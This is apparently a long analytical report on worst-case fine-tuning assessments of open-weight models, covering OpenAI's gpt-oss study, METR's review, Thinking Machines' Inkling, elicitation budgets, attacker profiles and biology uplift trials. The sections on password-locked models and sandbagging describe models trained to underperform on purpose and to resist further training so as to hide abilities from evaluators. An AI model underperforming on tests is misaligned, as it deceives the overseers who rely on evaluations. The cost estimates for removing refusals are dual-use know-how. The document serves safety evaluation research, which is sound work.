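The two main sources of improvement, removing refusals and browsing, helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. Even after the team trained the model to solve challenges with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The team had blocked pages with published solutions, which makes the test more realistic because a new target has none.

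Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model misunderstood time limits, wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches. These failures had little to do with knowledge of hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so it is unsurprising that a few hundred more puzzles did not fix these problems.

This explanation does not establish how much a different attacker could achieve. Software around the model could handle some of these problems, for example by tracking time limits or correcting badly formed commands. Wallace and colleagues did not build a more elaborate scaffold, but they cite studies in which using one agent to track progress and assign tasks to others improved hacking performance.

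Using more computation to answer each question did not help much in biology. The team had several copies of the model answer the same question independently and took the most common answer. This brought no further improvement on the tacit-knowledge test, which makes sense if the copies share the same gaps in knowledge.

### What halving the biology data appeared to do

OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several general biology-related datasets by about half to limit what the model learned about dangerous biology. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than a similar model trained on the full datasets.

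OpenAI had such a model in o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well as gpt-oss on general benchmarks and whose developers had not made the same data cut. The team removed o4-mini's refusals with the same fine-tuning data they had used for gpt-oss and gave both models the biology tests. The models scored similarly, so halving the data appears to have had no substantial effect.

Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer from this that if having half as much biology data did little harm, an attacker who gave gpt-oss more of it might gain little. But the two models may differ in ways other than their biology data, and a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker restored the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed altogether. The team did not try this, and they list it as one way they may have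 underestimated the worst case.

### Limits and wording of the conclusion

Wallace and colleagues give two other reasons a real attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the skills unevenly. The hacking set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were also simple, giving the model little more than a browser or a terminal.

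Their comparison with other open-weight models also has weaknesses. They lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, and some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide. They argue that most differences in the set-up favored gpt-oss, so when another model scored higher anyway, it was more capable. That argument doesn't apply where gpt-oss scored higher, because the extra training or the browser might account for its lead.

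They conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, but does not significantly advance it. They describe the added risk as small and the results as noisy. They expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models could reach the High capability level.

The last sentence of the abstract has changed since August 2025, though the findings before it are the same. On OpenAI's website, Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR version, they write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The sentence now makes a claim about harm in the world instead of describing how OpenAI made a decision, and proxy tests can support that claim only indirectly.

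### METR's review of OpenAI's methods

Before finishing the study, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its approach. It showed them an early draft, details of the training data and results from a trial run of the method on o4-mini. According to METR, OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' advice.

OpenAI kept the review narrow. It would consider a recommendation only if it concerned elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example of such an attacker is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights for others to build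 on.

Within these limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check the robustness of ProtocolQA;
- add training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely;
- show how scores change with more computation at the time of answering;
- state its assumptions about attackers with few resources;
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability;
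- publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High.

ProtocolQA featured so heavily because it was the only test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. If a model's classification depends on whether it still falls short somewhere, an error in that test could change the classification. An earlier version of ProtocolQA did overestimate how well models performed, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also credits the reviewers' advice for the added training data on protocol errors and for TroubleshootingBench.

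METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and says the sixth, on the criteria for High, was only partially addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes such judgments through a "holistic process" that weighs test results together with threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

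This is a serious gap in the study. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts on three of the four main biology tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what combination of scores would have counted as High, or whether the company decided this before seeing the results. METR suggests a practical compromise for future releases, in which a developer shares its current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

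METR gives two different counts of how many of its 17 recommendations OpenAI adopted. It writes that OpenAI's model card indicates nine, but the figures in METR's own summary table add up to eight. The model card gives no separate total for METR. In the card, OpenAI reports that it received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR's figure of nine may come from that count of highly urgent recommendations.

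OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations. At least one reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test imperfectly reflects real laboratory work, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. It also declined to use a stronger scaffold in every test, because it expected little improvement. The third recommendation was to measure how far an open-weight model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that its closed models already answered almost all of the harmless proxy questions.

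METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. It says its conclusions did not change, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR had originally mentioned differences between the draft and published papers when discussing the criteria for High, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The edit concerned the recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit, but readers cannot learn what the differences were.

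### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Both accept text, images and sound. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

Thinking Machines focused mainly on marginal risk. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither model was among the most capable available, so the decision depended on whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether features such as image and sound input, or the ease of customizing the models, could make a harmful ability easier to use.

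Thinking Machines tested for this in three ways. Its own staff ran tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, tests of general misuse, and tests with harmful and harmless versions of similar requests in 17 languages. It then gave four outside organizations early access:

| Tester | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders |
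| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking abilities |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knows it is under test |

According to Thinking Machines' summary, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. In tests that concerned safeguards, they did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

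In the third part, the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and then ran its tests of weapons-related and hacking abilities on them. The company reported that these versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines presents this as an attempt to bring out worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removes refusals. It does not mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. On this description, the study tested only the refusal-suppressed versions, so it does not show how much domain training would add. OpenAI's results might suggest that it would add little, but they come from a different model with different training, and OpenAI's biology version also benefited from practice with a browser.

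The company discloses too little for outsiders to judge how hard it tried. It does not give:

- the scores of the refusal-suppressed versions on any dangerous-capability test;
- the method, data or computing budget of the fine-tuning;
- the refusal rates before and after;
- the open-weight models it used for comparison on these tests;
- the result that would have stopped the release.

It also leaves unclear whether the outside testers received the refusal-suppressed versions or only Inkling with its safety training in place. The version used could have made a large difference to FAR.AI's findings on weapons-related and hacking abilities.

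The safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) are for the released version. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, Inkling scored 98.6%, about the same as the eight other models in the comparison.

The conclusion is still plausible. The same card compares Inkling with named open-weight models on general benchmarks, and Inkling often scored lower. For example, it scored 87.2% on the hardest set of GPQA science questions, against 89.5% for GLM-5.2, and 63.8% on a test of work at a computer terminal, against 82.7%. A model that is less capable overall than one already available for download is less likely to be far ahead of it in a dangerous field. But this evidence is indirect, because two models with similar general scores can differ widely in a specific field such as virology.

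Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small scores 89.5% on the same science questions, higher than the full-sized Inkling. The compressed version of Inkling-Small needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory and can run on a single high-end processor, while the compressed Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes. More attackers could therefore afford to run and retrain the smaller model. The company reaches the same conclusion for both models in almost identical words, but gives no separate results for the dangerous-capability tests.

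Thinking Machines describes its approach as a high-level framework and accepts that its safety testing will have to change as its models approach the frontier. It plans to publish a more detailed version covering its evaluations and the conditions under which it would stop a release.

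## How much effort should the assessors spend on fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines reported that its fine-tuned versions of Inkling provided no new uplift, but did not say how much work went into them. The result is hard to interpret without that figure, because a model that fails a test after a day of fine-tuning might pass it after a month. OpenAI at least described the attacker and the budget it assumed for gpt-oss.

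The elicitation budget is everything the assessors spend on bringing out a model's abilities. It has six parts, and a useful assessment reports all of them:

- the computing used for training, including failed runs;
- the training data, with its source and who checked it;
- the number of people who worked on it and what they are expert in;
- the calendar time;
- the scaffold, meaning the software that gives the model tools, memory and several attempts;
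- the computation at use, meaning how much text the model may produce and how many attempts it gets at each task.

More effort on one part of an assessment does not always make up for too little on another. Extra computing will not correct mistakes in the training examples, and a well-trained model can still fail a long hacking task if the assessors cut it off too early. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could produce more tokens. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes this to mean that earlier evaluations, with their small token limits, underestimated attackers.

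Time is often the tightest constraint for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that some get no access before release, some get less than a week and some get more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also proposes three levels of access, and evaluators can fine-tune the model only at the deepest. An outside team with a few days and only chat access therefore cannot do worst-case fine-tuning.

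### Which attacker a budget represents

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, classifies attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Attackers can change a model's weights if they have at least the second-highest level of technical skill, "Expert". Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning at the second-highest level of money, $1 million to $10 million.

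Zhang separates the attributes because real attackers are strong in some and weak in others. One example is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone and has access to a university laboratory and several months to spare, but has less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. Another is a criminal group of five that has rented infrastructure, up to $1 million and good software skills, but knows little about its targets and wants results within a week. These attackers call for different tests, even though a developer could describe both as "moderately capable". The graduate already knows the biology, so assessors should test whether the model helps with planning and logistics. For the criminals, they should test how much it speeds up research on a target.

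Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that several describe no attacker, while others use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them. The most specific policy, from Magic, a company that builds coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

The table below matches four kinds of attacker to elicitation budgets. The sums and times come from Zhang's levels, but the four groups and the work matched to each are only illustrative.

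| Attacker | Money and time | Work that would represent this attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Under $1,000; days or weeks | Prompting, using ready-made software and any modified version already online |
| Skilled individual | $1,000 to $50,000; up to six months | Training an adapter on public data, with a simple scaffold |
| Funded group | $50,000 to $10 million; months | Reinforcement learning, expert-written data, a custom scaffold and many trial runs |
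| State | Over $10 million; six months or more | Large-scale further training on private data, with a large specialist staff |

A developer will rarely be able to reproduce the effort described in the last row. It may not need to, because a state that can train its own comparable model gains less from the release.

A novice can download a model that a funded group has trained, and so can get more than the first row shows. Assessors therefore need separate assumptions about who modifies the model and who uses it. To test what novices could do, assessors should match the training budget to that of the most capable group likely to share its work, and match the scaffold, the number of attempts and the person typing the prompts to the novice.

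### What the computing costs

Training involves roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's output, and about four more go into working out how to change the weights. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, which makes them much cheaper to train than their full size suggests. In symbols,

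C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and T the number of training tokens.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and an attacker trains it on a billion tokens, about as much text as several thousand books. This takes 6 × 41 billion × 1 billion, or about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. An H100 processor might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, so training would take about 615,000 seconds, or 170 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $340. Training only an adapter would save up to a third of the operations, because it skips calculating changes to the original weights.

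The total is less than 0.01% of the 2.1 million hours that went into training gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model. It also fits an older survey of techniques for improving finished models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) found that the fine-tuning these techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

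### Why the rest usually costs more

The formula leaves out memory. At two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights also requires storing the planned changes and several running totals, which raises the total to around 16 bytes per parameter, or 200 processors. Training an adapter on a compressed copy of the model could fit on a single machine with eight of these processors.

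Zhang puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000, so buying the eight processors would cost $320,000 and buying the 200 would cost $8 million. Renting is far cheaper for a single job, but the attacker has to find a supplier with enough processors free at once and keep them working in step. If the processors spend half their time waiting for one another, the rental bill doubles.

Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating the model's own attempts. A run that goes through 1,000 tasks ten times, with 16 attempts at each task per pass and 20,000 tokens per attempt, produces 3.2 billion tokens. Training on them would take about 550 processor-hours by the same formula. Generating them needs only a third as many operations, but processors generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. If they perform operations at a tenth of the speed, generation takes another 1,800 processor-hours.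 One run then costs about $4,700, and 20 trial runs to find settings that work cost about $95,000. This estimate excludes the simulated computer that hacking tasks need for every attempt.

Good data can cost even more. If a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to write and check each example, 1,000 examples cost $200,000, nearly 600 times the $340 for the simple training run. The attacker also has to find or pay for the skill to make everything work.

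These prices and quantities are assumptions, and a real project's could be several times higher or lower. But they show why readers can learn little about how hard the assessors tried from processor-hours alone.

### Has the model reached its limit?

Assessors can check whether they are close to the most a model can do by running the whole exercise at several budgets. They can then plot the score against the logarithm of the effort, so that each step along the horizontal axis is, say, a tenfold increase. If the last few steps add almost nothing, more of the same work is unlikely to help. If the score is still climbing, the highest score so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

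Here is an invented example. The developer has decided that a score of 55 out of 100 will stop the release.

| Total spending | Best score | Gain from the previous budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 31 | |
| $10,000 | 40 | 9 |
| $100,000 | 46 | 6 |
| $1 million | 50 | 4 |

All four scores are below 55, and the gains are shrinking. To estimate what an attacker with $10 million could reach, the assessors might fit a straight line to the points. The line rises by 6.3 points for each tenfold increase in spending and gives a score of about 58, which would stop the release. They might instead notice that each gain is two-thirds of the one before. If that pattern continues, the next gain would be 2.7 points, the score at $10 million would be about 53, and the model would pass. With unlimited spending, the score would level off at 58.

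The assessors cannot tell from four points which curve is right. Even if the straight line is right, the usual 95% prediction interval at $10 million runs from about 45 to 70. If the test has 400 questions and the results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 3.5 points, so the last gain of 4 points could easily be noise. The assessors would probably learn more from adding questions, repeating training runs and testing a few intermediate budgets than from one very expensive run.

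There is little published evidence on the shape of such curves. In a call for research proposals open until April 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy listed as open questions the returns on investing in different improvements and how those returns vary between models. Until there are better measurements, assessors should report the estimates from both curves and base the decision on the one that implies greater risk.

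### Adding a margin for later methods

An effort curve shows what today's methods can achieve. People will still be using published weights when better methods appear, so the assessors also need to allow for future improvements.

Davidson and colleagues offer a way to think about the size of this allowance. They reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, having it reason step by step and choosing the best of many answers. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

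Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5.

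Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains also depend heavily on the test. One method, which combined cleaning the training data with taking the most common of many answers, had a gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks and more than 6 on two broader science benchmarks.

To use such a figure, assessors have to convert it into points on their own test. Suppose that ten times as much training compute raises the score by 10 points across a family of similar models. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 is then worth 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 points, and a gain of 20 is worth about 13. In the example above, a margin of 7 points would lower the threshold for stopping the release from 55 to 48. The model has already scored 50, so it would fail without any extrapolation.

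Davidson and colleagues call such a margin a "safety buffer". It should cover only improvements that the assessors have not already used. Reasoning step by step was a separate technique in 2023, but developers now train models to do it, so counting it again would make the margin too large. A developer can check its margin by applying the best current methods to a model it released a year or two ago and measuring how far the score rises above its original estimate.

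### When the curve levels off too early

A flat curve can also mean that the method has reached its limit even though the model could still improve. This is hard to tell with an ordinary model because nobody knows its maximum performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose maximum performance they knew.

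Researchers trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and checked how much of the hidden ability came back.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. Training on one group of problems often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

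Demonstrations from a weaker model gave a much worse result. The locked models did better than that weaker model but often stayed well below their known ceiling, however many demonstrations the researchers added. An assessor who plotted score against the number of examples would have seen the curve level off and might have concluded that the model could do no better. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to bring out weapons-related and hacking abilities.

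They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write good answers but a computer can recognize them. In one method, the model produced 640 solutions per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution to learn from at first. An assessor who relies on reinforcement learning should therefore report how often the model succeeded at the start of training. If it almost never did, a low final score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

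*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective on password-locked models, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026).

A password lock is probably easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in a real model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. The method also tests only whether elicitation can recover an ability the model already has, and gives little evidence about how much an attacker could teach the model.

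### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also hide an ability because it recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several other ways this could happen. A malicious developer could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests. Careless training could have the same effect by accident. For example, training meant to remove refusals could stop the model from openly declining but leave it giving deliberately poor answers. The assessors' own refusal-suppressed version could then score low, and counting refusals would not reveal why.

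Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators could detect models trained to underperform. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. A second team had to work out which two. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly suspected all three of the models that had not been trained to underperform, partly because the first team had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

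In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned each one on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This raised the scores of one underperforming model so sharply that they confidently identified it. They missed the other, which underperformed only on hacking puzzles that required tools, because they ran out of time to set up training for those puzzles. When the researchers tried this training after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training against refusals produced no improvement in either model.

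The testers still judged only two of the five correctly, because one correct example sometimes improved an honest model too. One honest model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. This makes it hard to tell whether a model is hiding something, but it matters much less in a worst-case assessment, which estimates what the model can do after training. An attacker could make the same improvement, so the higher score is the right one to use, whatever the reason for the lower one.

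Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on correct examples of the test tasks to remove possible sandbagging. Their evidence is narrow, because it comes from password-locked models, the underperforming models in the main game all derived from a single Llama model, and only one team tested them. Later studies give more reason for caution. Jang and colleagues found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, although supervised training on harmless examples quickly restored their abilities. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that also partly resists other kinds of further training.

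Researchers deliberately made all of these models underperform, and Taylor and colleagues thought in 2025 that basic monitoring would probably catch current models that underperformed on their own. For now, the sensible precaution is to include some supervised training on correct answers for every type of task in the assessment, rather than rely only on reinforcement learning or the removal of refusals. This becomes harder once a model knows more than the people writing the answers, because nobody can then write answers as good as the model could give at full ability.

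### Too much effort or too little?

A developer might object that tests using its own engineers, software and data overstate the danger from ordinary attackers. Some evidence supports this. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. People with that budget are unlikely to run a million-dollar reinforcement-learning project, and cancelling a release because of what such a project showed would hurt researchers and businesses that would have used the model well.

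Only one group has to do the work and publish the result, and it need not be malicious, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. But someone with the money and skill must also be willing to publish, and fine-tuning experiments can't show whether anyone is. Reporting the scores at several budgets helps decision-makers judge how likely this is. If a model crosses the threshold after $10,000 of work, thousands of people could probably do the same. If it crosses only after $5 million, decision-makers can ask who would spend that much and what they would do with the result.

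Other critics think developers do too little. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies underestimate the risks when they don't train and test versions specialized in a dangerous task. A commenter on the essay adds that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when the model is released. A few specialists cannot try in a few weeks everything that thousands of users will try over several years, with cheaper processors and better software. The cost of removing refusals, for example, has already fallen steeply.

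Most of those users will not be looking for dangerous abilities, and the improvements they find will not simply add together. Davidson and colleagues say it is unclear how much different techniques can improve a model when combined. A safety margin covers some of the remaining gap, and developers can repeat the assessment when a major new method appears. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked which advances should trigger a retest. The answer matters less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a bad result can no longer stop the release. Developers can still use the result to warn defenders and change their decision about the next model.

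I find the second objection harder to answer, since a margin based on past progress may be too small for the next advance. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". More fine-tuning effort gives better evidence of safety, but not proof. A developer has little basis for releasing a model that stays just below the threshold after a small, short exercise, and a much better one if the model stays far below it after expert-led training at several budgets.

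## Which dangerous capabilities and behaviours should the fine-tuned model be tested for?

A large elicitation budget is of little use if assessors measure the wrong abilities. No developer can test for every harm, so each has to choose the fields where a published model could contribute to severe damage, then the tasks within them at which attackers usually fail. Some attackers lack knowledge, while others have it but lack practical skill or can't keep a long project going when things go wrong. Fine-tuning helps more with some of these problems than with others.

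Which fields are tested depends partly on company policy. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it did not track persuasion under its policy, so the fine-tuning study left persuasion out.

### Biology and chemistry

Textbooks and papers contain much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon, but they often omit the small practical details that make an experiment work, and they can't supply materials or manual skill. A language model can explain a method, help plan the work and suggest why an experiment failed. Training on specialist data, especially unpublished laboratory notes, could plausibly make it better at all three, but a person would still have to do the laboratory work.

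Some tests mainly measure knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and researchers also use it to test methods for removing such knowledge, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are closer to practical work.

Expert scores differ so much between tests that "better than experts" means little by itself. Experts average 22% on the original version of SecureBio's virology test, which includes images, while the expert baseline on OpenAI's Tacit Knowledge test is 80%. A model that scored 30% on the virology test would beat the experts but still get most questions wrong, and a novice might not notice which answers were wrong.

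Chemistry gets less attention than biology. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on questions from both fields, but the tests they describe in this area are all biological. Making a chemical weapon involves different obstacles, such as obtaining controlled ingredients and handling toxic substances, so a developer needs separate tests to support a claim about chemistry.

### From a test score to real harm

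A proxy test shows whether a model can answer questions. A longer, realistic task, such as planning an experiment and correcting it as results come in, shows whether the model can put its knowledge to use. Neither shows whether a person would succeed more often with the model's help. To measure that, researchers run an uplift trial, randomly giving some participants the model and comparing their success with that of the others. The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Even a trial uses a harmless substitute for the weapon, and it doesn't measure whether anyone would want to make a real one.

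Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet with language models blocked, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods, and had to work out which items in an inventory they needed.

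The tasks modeled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so language models could have greatly reduced the success rate, had no effect on it, or more than doubled it.

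Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, so it was too small for the much lower rates they found. By the usual formula, they would have needed around 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind would be about 1.4 times as high with language models (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it is weaker evidence than a result on the planned outcome. But other measures also favoured the people with language models. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without language models.

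Applying the 1.4 figure, or its upper limit, to a fine-tuned model of late 2026 would be a mistake, because the trial used general models from mid-2025. Their safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off, but the models were not versions trained for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The trial is more useful for working out which obstacles fine-tuning might remove. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, and a newer or better-trained model might not. Other obstacles had more to do with the user and the hands-on lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

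Language models helped much more when the work was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so a model's good score can overstate how well a novice will do with its help. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that much of the benefit seen on computer tasks does not carry over to laboratory work.

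Most developers couldn't run an eight-week laboratory trial before every release, but they could run one occasionally, record progress at each step as Hong and colleagues did, and check which proxy tests best predict that progress. Until someone does this for fine-tuned models, a high proxy score means the model may have cleared one obstacle, while a low score on a well-made test is reasonable evidence that the obstacle remains.

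### When the training resembles the test

Worst-case fine-tuning makes test scores harder to trust. Assessors try to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field, and the most obvious training data are often questions much like those in the test. The score can then rise because the model has learned the subject, which helps an attacker, or because it has got used to the style of question or memorized particular answers, which usually doesn't.

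OpenAI's study shows how easily training and test material can end up closely related. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on cloning problems from LAB-Bench, which also includes ProtocolQA. They also used a training set built with Gryphon Scientific, which had helped build two of their four main biology tests. People who write both sets may return to the same facts and kinds of question, even if no test questions leaked into the training. The team also trained on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP would be a poor test of that version.

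Some similarity is useful, because a model that is unfamiliar with a type of question may score below its real ability. The difficulty is telling that kind of improvement from memorization, and assessors have several ways to do it:

- They can write a test from new material, as OpenAI did for TroubleshootingBench.
- They can keep a second test hidden from everyone who chooses the training data, the settings or the moment to stop.
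- They can block web pages that contain the answers, if the model has a browser.
- They can train another copy on harmless questions in the same format, to measure the effect of practice alone.

In a hypothetical case, assessors have two 200-question tests, one written by the people who wrote the training data and the other from a new source. The developer has decided that a score of 60 on either test would stop the release.

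| Version | Familiar test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-suppressed | 50 | 48 |
| Trained on harmless questions in the same format | 58 | 49 |
| Domain-trained | 66 | 53 |

Domain training raised the score on the familiar test by 16 points, but training a copy on harmless questions raised it by half as much. On the fresh test, domain training added only 5 points. Most of the improvement on the familiar test therefore seems to come from practice or memorization.

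Under the developer's rule, a score of 66 stops the release. The score of 53 on the fresh test is too uncertain to justify setting the 66 aside as inflated, because its 95% interval runs from about 46 to 60. The assessors should add fresh questions before anyone overrules the first result.

Evaluators should also read the answers that improved. An attacker may need only one procedure, so a model that learned that procedure correctly in training is dangerous even if the improvement doesn't carry over to other questions.

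### Models trained on DNA

Some open-weight biology models work with genetic sequences instead of conversation. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter of DNA, and researchers use it to judge the effects of mutations and to propose new sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data so that the published model would be bad at working with them. Such a model has no refusals to remove, but an attacker could fine-tune it on the missing data. The assessment should therefore measure how much fine-tuning improves the model's abilities in the excluded area.

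A common measure of success is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the letters that actually come next. For a sequence of N letters,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th letter. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans, and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they trained another copy on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The table gives the median perplexities:

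| Version | The 110 training viruses | The 12 unseen viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
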